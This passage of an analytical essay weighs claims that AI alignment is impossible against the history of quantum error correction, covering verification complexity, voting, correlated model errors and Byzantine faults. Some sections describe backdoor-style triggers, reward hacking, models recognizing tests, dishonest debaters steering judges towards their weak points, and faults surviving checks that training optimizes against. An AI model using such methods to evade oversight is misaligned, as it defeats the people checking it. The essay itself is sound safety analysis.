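| A thousand people and AIs | 100 | 1,000 | 7 × 10⁸ |
| As many agents as there are people alive | 100 | 8 billion | 4 × 10²² |
| One developer and one AI, with a separate objective for every 100-bit situation | 10³⁰ | 2 | 3 × 10³¹ |

The second case comes to about 83 megabytes, less than many short videos. The third comes to more than 600 gigabytes per agent, which is large but not absurd. The bound is prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, as in the last case. Nayebi's result therefore rules out encoding every human value separately, but not encoding a limited list of them.

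He proves a much higher bound for methods that first reconcile the agents' beliefs in a particular way, with each message changing them only gradually. This bound is proportional to

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If a situation is a 1,000-bit text, D is about 10³⁰¹. With one objective, two agents and ν = 0.1, the minimum is about 4 × 10³⁰⁰ bits, which no computer could ever send.

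But human values, unlike these worst-case beliefs, have patterns that let a message about one situation settle many others. For example, the rule "don't help anyone make poison" covers a vast number of texts in a few words.

Nayebi calculates how long one method would take for agents with limited computing power. The agents estimate one another's beliefs by simulating possible conversations, and they must be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. In his example, two agents start with the same basic beliefs and discuss one objective, with ε and δ both set to one half. The upper bound on the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits, but it applies to his method and doesn't prove that every method is slow.

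He also proves that, with any method of this simulating type, two agents whose beliefs differ by only about one part in a billion may need about a billion samples before their first message. He concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large systems. This goes further than the theorem, which shows that sampling will miss rare situations but not that the AI will behave badly in them. The theorem does support his advice to concentrate testing on the situations where failure would be most dangerous.

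Nayebi calls alignment "tractable in principle" if people limit the objectives and use the structure of the task. In follow-up work, he identified a small set of objectives for corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. He also showed that safety can be checked efficiently over a limited number of future steps. An AI also doesn't have to agree with people about everything to be safe, because its own estimate matters much less if it leaves the decision to a person.

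### Whether safety is too hard to verify or too rare to find

Yao (2025) makes the most sweeping claims in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that verifying an AI's safety is computationally intractable, that safe systems are vanishingly rare, and that training for greater capability works against safety.

His verification result is that checking a system for safety is coNP-complete. When the answer to a problem in the class coNP is no, a single counterexample proves it and can be checked quickly. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves every case of them efficiently.

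The proof starts from a logical formula with m variables, each true or false. Yao builds a system that reads m bits and acts safely if they make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete.

The proof is correct, but it covers only extremely strict safety requirements. If the formula is false for a single input, the system fails on a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of its inputs, so the problem is hard only if the permitted failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao says that high-stakes uses require a failure rate of about one in a billion, and that this falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. In fact, this rate gets further from the region his proof covers as the system gets more complex. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is 29 or less,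 and a computer can test every input of such a system, since there are at most 540 million.

Random testing can check the same requirement for larger systems. If a system passes three billion independent random tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a billion, however many possible inputs there are. At a thousand tests a second, this takes 35 days.

Yao answers that a capable AI or an attacker will look for the rare inputs that cause failure instead of choosing inputs at random. This is a good objection to relying on average failure rates. His example is a system that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret cryptographic key. With a 128-bit key, random tests would almost certainly never trigger the fault, and finding it by studying the system can be as hard as breaking the encryption.

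However, a system can sometimes be made safe without finding its fault. Yao defines harm by the system's output alone, so a filter like Melo and colleagues' that can recognize harmful outputs would block them whatever triggered them. It would also make the system in his coNP proof safe without solving the formula. As before, the difficulty is writing a good enough judge.

His claim that safe systems are rare has two parts. He first argues that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have zero volume among all possible settings, so training would almost never find one. The proof takes a safe network and changes its parameters slightly, in a direction that reduces its safety margin. If the margin was exactly at the required minimum, any such change makes the network unsafe. If the margin was larger, small enough changes leave it safe, so the network is surrounded by other safe networks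 that together have positive volume.

Yao's own experiment doesn't fit the claim either. He drew 50,000 simple systems at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) met his safety limit. If the set of safe systems had zero volume, he would almost certainly have found none.

He also counts the 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes or no answer to every 10-bit input. If only one of them is safe, the chance of picking it at random is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. But the function that tests whether a 10-bit number is even is equally rare, and a programmer can write it in one line. Nobody builds systems by picking functions at random, so rarity alone doesn't make a function hard to find.

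Another of Yao's theorems states that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a system that none of them can align. This is false as stated, because a technique that replaces every system with one that always refuses would make them all safe. A system that always refuses is useless, so a valid impossibility theorem has to require usefulness as well as safety.

Yao's central argument does not depend on these theorems. He says that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but that teaching an AI to be safe would require examples that cover all the rules. Machine learning does not generally need complete examples, however, since models learn to recognize cats without seeing every possible cat. The argument is stronger for rare disasters, because a model that has seen few or no examples may generalize badly, though how badly is an empirical question.

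He ends with three options: limit capability, accept some risk, or develop new methods that make systems safe by construction. The last is close to what Melo and colleagues propose.

### Perfect control and conflicting values

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects dozens of impossibility results that bear on AI. It concludes that those based on logical deduction, such as Rice's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of security. It also includes an argument by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, that people cannot both benefit from a superior intelligence and remain safely in control of it. He developed the theme in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

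His proof is about explicit control, in which the AI carries out every order literally. It uses orders that refer to themselves, such as an order to disobey, which the AI fails to carry out whatever it does. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof applies to controlling any sufficiently complex agent, including a person, and even to self-control. The proof doesn't settle whether people could control an AI that interprets orders with common sense or works out what they intend. Brcic and Yampolskiy also note that the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable rules out precise and consistent predictions but not ones that are good enough.

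Two other results in the survey are about values. One shows that behavior alone does not reveal what someone wants, even if we prefer the simplest explanation. A chess player who loses may have played badly or may have lost on purpose. An AI that learns values by watching people therefore needs some assumptions about how people make decisions. The other, Arrow's theorem, shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. An AI that serves many people therefore cannot combine their preferences in an ideal way, and the same limit applies to elections.

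The table sorts the main arguments by what they rule out.

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues, Rice's theorem | a universal checker | proofs about particular systems |
| Gumbau Mezquita on self-modification | a universal checker for updates | updates that come with a proof |
| Gumbau Mezquita on testing | a perfect guarantee from finite tests | proofs based on the program itself |
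| Yampolskiy on explicit control | perfect obedience to literal orders | AI that interprets orders sensibly |
| Nayebi, Arrow's theorem | satisfying every value at once | a short list of objectives, or a compromise |
| Yao on verification | an efficient universal checker for near-perfect safety | looser limits, filters, systems designed for checking |
| Yao on rarity | any adequate system, if the proofs worked | the proofs do not establish it |

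A proof that no adequate system is possible would have to show that every useful design, including those built to be easy to check, causes more harm than people would accept. Yao's argument and the claim that error correction cannot keep an advanced AI safe are both of this kind. Nobody has proved that an adequate system is possible either, because the systems that engineers have formally verified are far simpler than the leading AI models.

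## How far the quantum case bears on alignment

Nobody has proved that an adequate AI system is possible or impossible, so some writers have looked to error correction for an answer. They start from similar facts and reach opposite conclusions.

### Irving: an AI could correct its own mistakes

In the blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving uses the classical and quantum threshold theorems to argue that advanced AI could avoid serious mistakes. People make errors at every level, from misspelled words to whole programs built on faulty assumptions, and Irving thinks they correct these errors too unevenly to get below a threshold. He argues that an AI that designed itself could build in enough correction at every level, and that a little more effort would then make errors in important decisions arbitrarily rare.

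Irving sees two difficulties. The first is that the idea of an error is fuzzy outside formal tasks, and defining it in general is as hard as formally specifying an AI. He answers that recognizing a mistake in a line of thought is often much easier than having the right thought, and that correction can work wherever this is true. The second is that loose associations between ideas are a source of creativity, which strict correction would suppress. He expects an AI to think loosely at first and then rework the important thoughts until they are rigorous.

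Even if he is right about both, his conclusion is about reliability, not goals. A quantum code preserves a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ whatever a and b are, and a fault-tolerant computer runs a badly written program as faithfully as a good one. An AI with excellent error correction would keep whatever goals it started with. His argument helps with alignment only if someone can give the AI the right goals, or a check that can tell right goals from wrong ones.

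### Ellen and Landry: no correction process can keep up

Remmelt Ellen, an organizer in the AI safety field, and Forrest Landry, a philosopher whose arguments Ellen has summarized, think that no method can keep an advanced AI safe in the long run. They mean an AI that learns continually and maintains its own hardware without human help. Their argument has four parts:

- **Monitoring.** Tracking the effects of one component takes several others, whose own effects also need tracking. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components.
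- **Definition.** Each level of a computer system needs its own idea of an error. Redundant copies repair flipped bits, checksums catch damaged network packets, and virus scanners look for known malicious programs. Success at one level says little about how to recognize errors at the next.
- **Delay.** Checking takes time. Meanwhile the effects of a change can escape into the world, where feedback may amplify them.
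- **Selection.** Changes that escape correction and help the machinery to persist will accumulate. Hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, so these changes would gradually make the environment unfit for human life.

Quantum error correction is a counterexample to the monitoring argument in its general form. A code needs fewer checks than it has qubits, and below the threshold the checking circuits remove more errors than they add. The computer never tracks its environment, because it only has to restore its own state.

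But the code can do this only because its designers defined which states are valid, and because noise usually acts on a few qubits at a time. An AI's actions affect the outside world, where nobody has a list of valid states. The arguments about definition and selection are therefore the stronger ones.

One critic replied that an initially aligned AI would foresee the selection effect and prevent it, and could design a successor with enough error-correcting codes to stay uncorrupted almost indefinitely. Ellen answered that error-correcting codes cannot do this at higher levels of a system, an objection that applies equally to Irving. The critic's reply also assumes that the AI is already aligned, so it cannot show how to align one.

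Others pointed out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, often by having a simple program check a complicated one. In response, Ellen and Landry's side cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight despite several layers of inspection. The example shows that controls sometimes fail, but their conclusion requires that no design can keep the failure rate low. They have given reasons to expect difficulty but have not proved that low failure rates are impossible.

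### Defining an error

In the threshold theorem, error is any difference between a noisy computer's output probabilities and those of an ideal circuit. Alignment has no equivalent of the ideal circuit, except in tasks where people can say exactly what the right answer is.

In such tasks, the method carries over almost unchanged. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier models that tried to solve the puzzle in one attempt rarely succeeded with more than about six disks.

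The team gave each move to a separate call of a small model and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 0.1% and a lead of three votes, about one move in a billion goes wrong, and about one attempt in a thousand at the whole puzzle fails. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four votes for the same failure rate. The system made all the moves without an error.

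*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that most teams of AI agents have no such protection. In von Neumann's circuits, several copies of the same result feed each gate. Agents who divide up a job do different parts of it, so a single failure can spoil the whole job. Meyerson and colleagues had to add the copies deliberately. They also put the winning strategy in the prompt and knew the right move in every position, whereas nobody has a comparable list of right answers for advising a government or running a company.

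Quantum codes also had to be designed for only a short list of errors, because a code that corrects bit flips, phase flips and both together corrects every other single-qubit error too. There is no known equivalent for AI. Developers can train a model against lying, resisting shutdown and cheating on tests, but no theorem guarantees that the model will also avoid combinations of these faults, or faults that nobody has listed.

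Meyerson and colleagues instead relied on symptoms of confusion. Confused models tended to give long or badly formatted answers, so the team discarded all such answers. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. But a model that pursues the wrong goal is not confused, and its answers may be short and well formatted.

### Checking without disturbing

AI models are easier to check than qubits in one respect, because developers can copy a model, reset it and run it a thousand times on the same input, and reading an answer does not change it.

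*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calculates how much such checks can achieve. If a checker accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, then by Bayes' rule each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by β/α, provided that the checkers' errors are independent. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an answer that starts at even odds reaches 9 to 1 after one acceptance and 729 to 1 after three. If the three checkers always make the same mistakes, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

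Aksu compares this to the threshold theorems. The critical value of β/α is 1, where the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so acceptance carries no information. A quantum computer has to meet a much stricter condition because its faulty checks can damage the data, whereas a faulty check of a written answer leaves the answer unchanged.

However, checks can change a model if developers train on the results. Training a model until it passes a check also rewards any faults that the check misses. Ellen makes this argument about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. If developers use it to find and remove unwanted goals, the ones that remain will be those it cannot detect. The noise in a quantum computer, by contrast, doesn't adapt to the syndrome measurements. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping some checks out of both training and the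 choice between models.

### Reliability amplification

The closest thing to fault tolerance in alignment research is reliability amplification, which Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed in 2016. He wanted to build strong AI systems by combining many calls to a weaker one, but combining calls makes the result less reliable. If a decision takes ten calls and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the decision goes wrong almost 10% of the time.

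Christiano's remedy is to use three agents. They discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent is malicious with probability ε, the chance that at least two are malicious is about 3ε². When only one is malicious, the result depends on whether the other two can recognize each other's proposals as good.

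In the best case, the error rate therefore falls from ε to about 3ε², and this leads to a threshold, as it does for concatenated codes. Suppose that combining calls multiplies the error rate by 10. After one round of combining and voting, it is

3 × (10ε)² = 300ε²

which is an improvement only if ε is below 1/300. Christiano expected agents to recognize good proposals imperfectly, in which case voting would only divide the error rate by some constant. The scheme would then work only if voting reduced errors by more than combining increased them.

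He also explained why this is harder than ordinary redundancy:

- **There may be many good answers.** Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If agents with different good answers can't agree, voting never brings the error rate below 1%. Without some assumption that rules this out, the problem as he stated it has no solution.
- **Decisions depend on earlier ones.** An action may make sense only as part of one agent's plan. If that agent fails later, the others must understand the plan well enough to continue it.
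- **The agents need similar abilities.** A malicious agent that is much smarter than the others can propose actions whose harm they will not notice.

Some inputs might also make every copy fail. Voting can't help with these, and it makes things worse if each copy fails more than half the time. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. He thought reliability amplification was probably possible but didn't prove a threshold for it.

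### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Redundancy helps little if all the copies fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models judging which of two answers was better.

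| Study | Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% by chance |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | correlation of forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 between people |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | correlation of errors between leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 0.07 between a leading model and one with freely available weights |

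Better models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for models sharing a company or basic design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy.

They also found that AI judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. This is a problem for plans to have AI systems supervise one another.

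Correlation limits what a vote can achieve. If the errors of n judges all have correlation ρ with one another, the judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44, so they were worth about 1.9 independent judges. Any number of such judges would be worth at most 2.3. The majority of the six was right 90% of the time, compared with 89% for the average member.

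Voting can even be worse than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Other results are more encouraging. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer in 530 math problems. They agreed on an answer graded as wrong for only 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and two of those answers were actually right. In the other four, the models shared an assumption, such as that the energy should be given per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

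Meyerson and colleagues used a single model, and its errors were still nearly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle a few moves were unusually hard for it, and one took 18 rounds of voting. These studies suggest that redundancy works well against careless slips but does little about shared misunderstandings.

Choosing different kinds of models also helps. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. They then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Shared failure beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the models'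 answers, used alone, predicted almost none of the shared failure.

All these studies measure errors on questions with known answers. None of them shows whether models from different companies would share a harmful goal, although similar training data and methods are a reason to worry that they might.

Correlated failures also matter for safety techniques. Suppose developers use ten techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers often favor techniques whose failures differ from the others', even if those techniques fail more often on their own.

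Quantum experiments have measured the same property with better results. On Google's chip, correlations between errors have been weak enough that larger codes have lower error rates.

### Deliberate errors

Noise has no goals, but a misaligned AI might cause errors on purpose, choosing the time and place where they do the most damage. Computer scientists have studied deliberate faults since 1980, when Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport analyzed what they later called the Byzantine generals problem. Several generals have to agree on a plan by sending messages, and some of them are traitors who may send different messages to different people. According to *Borrowed Judgment*, tolerating f traitors takes at least

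n = 3f + 1

participants, so fewer than one third of them may be faulty.

For example, suppose that in a group of three, a commander tells one officer to attack, and the other officer reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first officer can't tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the other officer is lying. With four participants and one traitor, the loyal officers can compare enough reports to agree on an order. If participants can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the loyal ones can reach agreement with any number of traitors, because an officer who hears a report of an order can ask to see the signed original.

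Redundancy can therefore defeat an adversary, however clever, as long as the number of faulty participants stays within a proven limit. The loyal generals follow a fixed procedure, and the proof covers anything the traitors might do. In Christiano's scheme, an adversary's intelligence matters because the agents discuss what to do and can persuade one another.

The procedure also ensures only that the loyal participants agree, not that their plan is good. The limit is useless without a reason to think that few participants are faulty, and if the participants are a thousand copies of one model with a harmful goal, all of them are traitors.

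Fault-tolerant quantum computing has similar limits. The proof by Aliferis and colleagues allows each fault to do the worst possible damage but assumes that faults are rare and that no adversary chooses where they occur. Researchers have also proved thresholds for several kinds of adversarial noise, though *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) notes that these are generally lower than the thresholds for random noise.

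### What can serve as the trusted base?

A quantum computer can rely on an ordinary computer to decode its syndromes. In alignment, one candidate for a component to rely on in this way is a simple program, such as a proof checker or a rule that blocks access to certain files. Such programs can be extremely reliable, but they only enforce what someone has specified precisely.

The other candidate is human judgment, which covers far more but makes systematic errors. Tiredness and haste cause fairly random mistakes, which a second or third judge may catch. Flattery and manipulation mislead many people in the same way, so extra judges help less.

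This matters for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of the points on which a debate could end. If debates ended on random points, the judge would decide 1% of debates wrongly. But a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weak points can steer the argument towards them, and the judge could then be wrong in almost every debate where that debater can reach one. Debate still works if the dishonest debater doesn't know where the weak points are, or if the honest one can keep the argument away from them. An average error rate is therefore not enough to show that debate is safe, just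 as an average gate error rate doesn't show whether the errors are correlated.

Some researchers hope that AI systems will study human errors and correct for them, much as physicists measure the noise on a chip. An AI would have to be fairly well aligned already to do this honestly. Each generation of systems might then make the next one better aligned, but the errors might grow if the first systems weren't aligned enough. The level of alignment needed would be a threshold, as in quantum error correction, but nobody knows how to measure where it lies or whether a given system is above it.

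### Testing at small scale

Quantum researchers could test their theory on three-qubit codes before moving on to larger ones, and a failed experiment wasted only machine time. Meyerson and colleagues had the same advantage. They measured the error rate on a sample of moves, found that it hardly changed as they added disks, and used it to choose the model and the number of votes before paying for the full run.

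Small tests are less informative about misalignment. A weak model may behave well because it cannot deceive anyone, and a stronger one may behave well only because it recognizes the test. Ellen adds that developers cannot learn by trial and error whether an AI will cause human extinction, because they could not try again if it did. Developers can still study milder failures in less capable systems, but it is hard to know how far the results carry over.

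Quantum computing has a milder version of this problem. Tests on small codes would have missed the rare bursts of errors on Google's chip.

### Other claims of impossibility

The quantum case is a biased example because people remember it as one where the pessimists were wrong. Other claims of impossibility have turned out to be correct.

In the early 1980s, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that a group of computers cannot be certain of reaching agreement if messages may take any length of time and even one computer may crash, because the others can't tell whether a silent computer has crashed or is only slow. The theorem is correct, but the machines in distributed databases reach agreement all the time, because their designers changed the assumptions. The theorem covers only procedures that make no random choices. Michael Ben-Or, who later proved a threshold theorem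 with Aharonov, soon showed that computers that make random choices can reach agreement with probability one. Other designs assume that messages will eventually start arriving within some time limit.

The no-cloning theorem and the limit on isolated reversible machines also still hold. Quantum computers work around the first with codes that make no copies and the second with a supply of fresh qubits.

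No change of design has made a perpetual motion machine possible. In 1775, the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for one, or for squaring the circle, doubling the cube or trisecting an angle, although it had no general proof that any of these was impossible. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that the three geometric constructions are impossible with ruler and compass, and physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. So the lack of a proof is not what made the quantum pessimists of the 1990s wrong, and it does not show that today's pessimists about alignment are wrong either.

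These cases differ in whether engineers can drop the assumption that causes the trouble. Designers could let computers toss coins to reach consensus or bring in fresh qubits to correct errors, but conservation of energy applies to every part anyone might add to a machine. The theorems about checking arbitrary programs are like the consensus result, because developers can choose to build systems that are easier to check.

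Ellen compares the search for safe advanced AI to the search for perpetual motion, though he accepts that flight and travel to the Moon also once seemed impossible. The comparison would hold if he and Landry could show that their selection effect, like the conservation of energy, applies to every possible design. That includes designs in which people keep control of the hardware, or in which the AI stops learning after its developers have tested it. Their argument does not cover these designs, because it is about AI that maintains itself and keeps learning.
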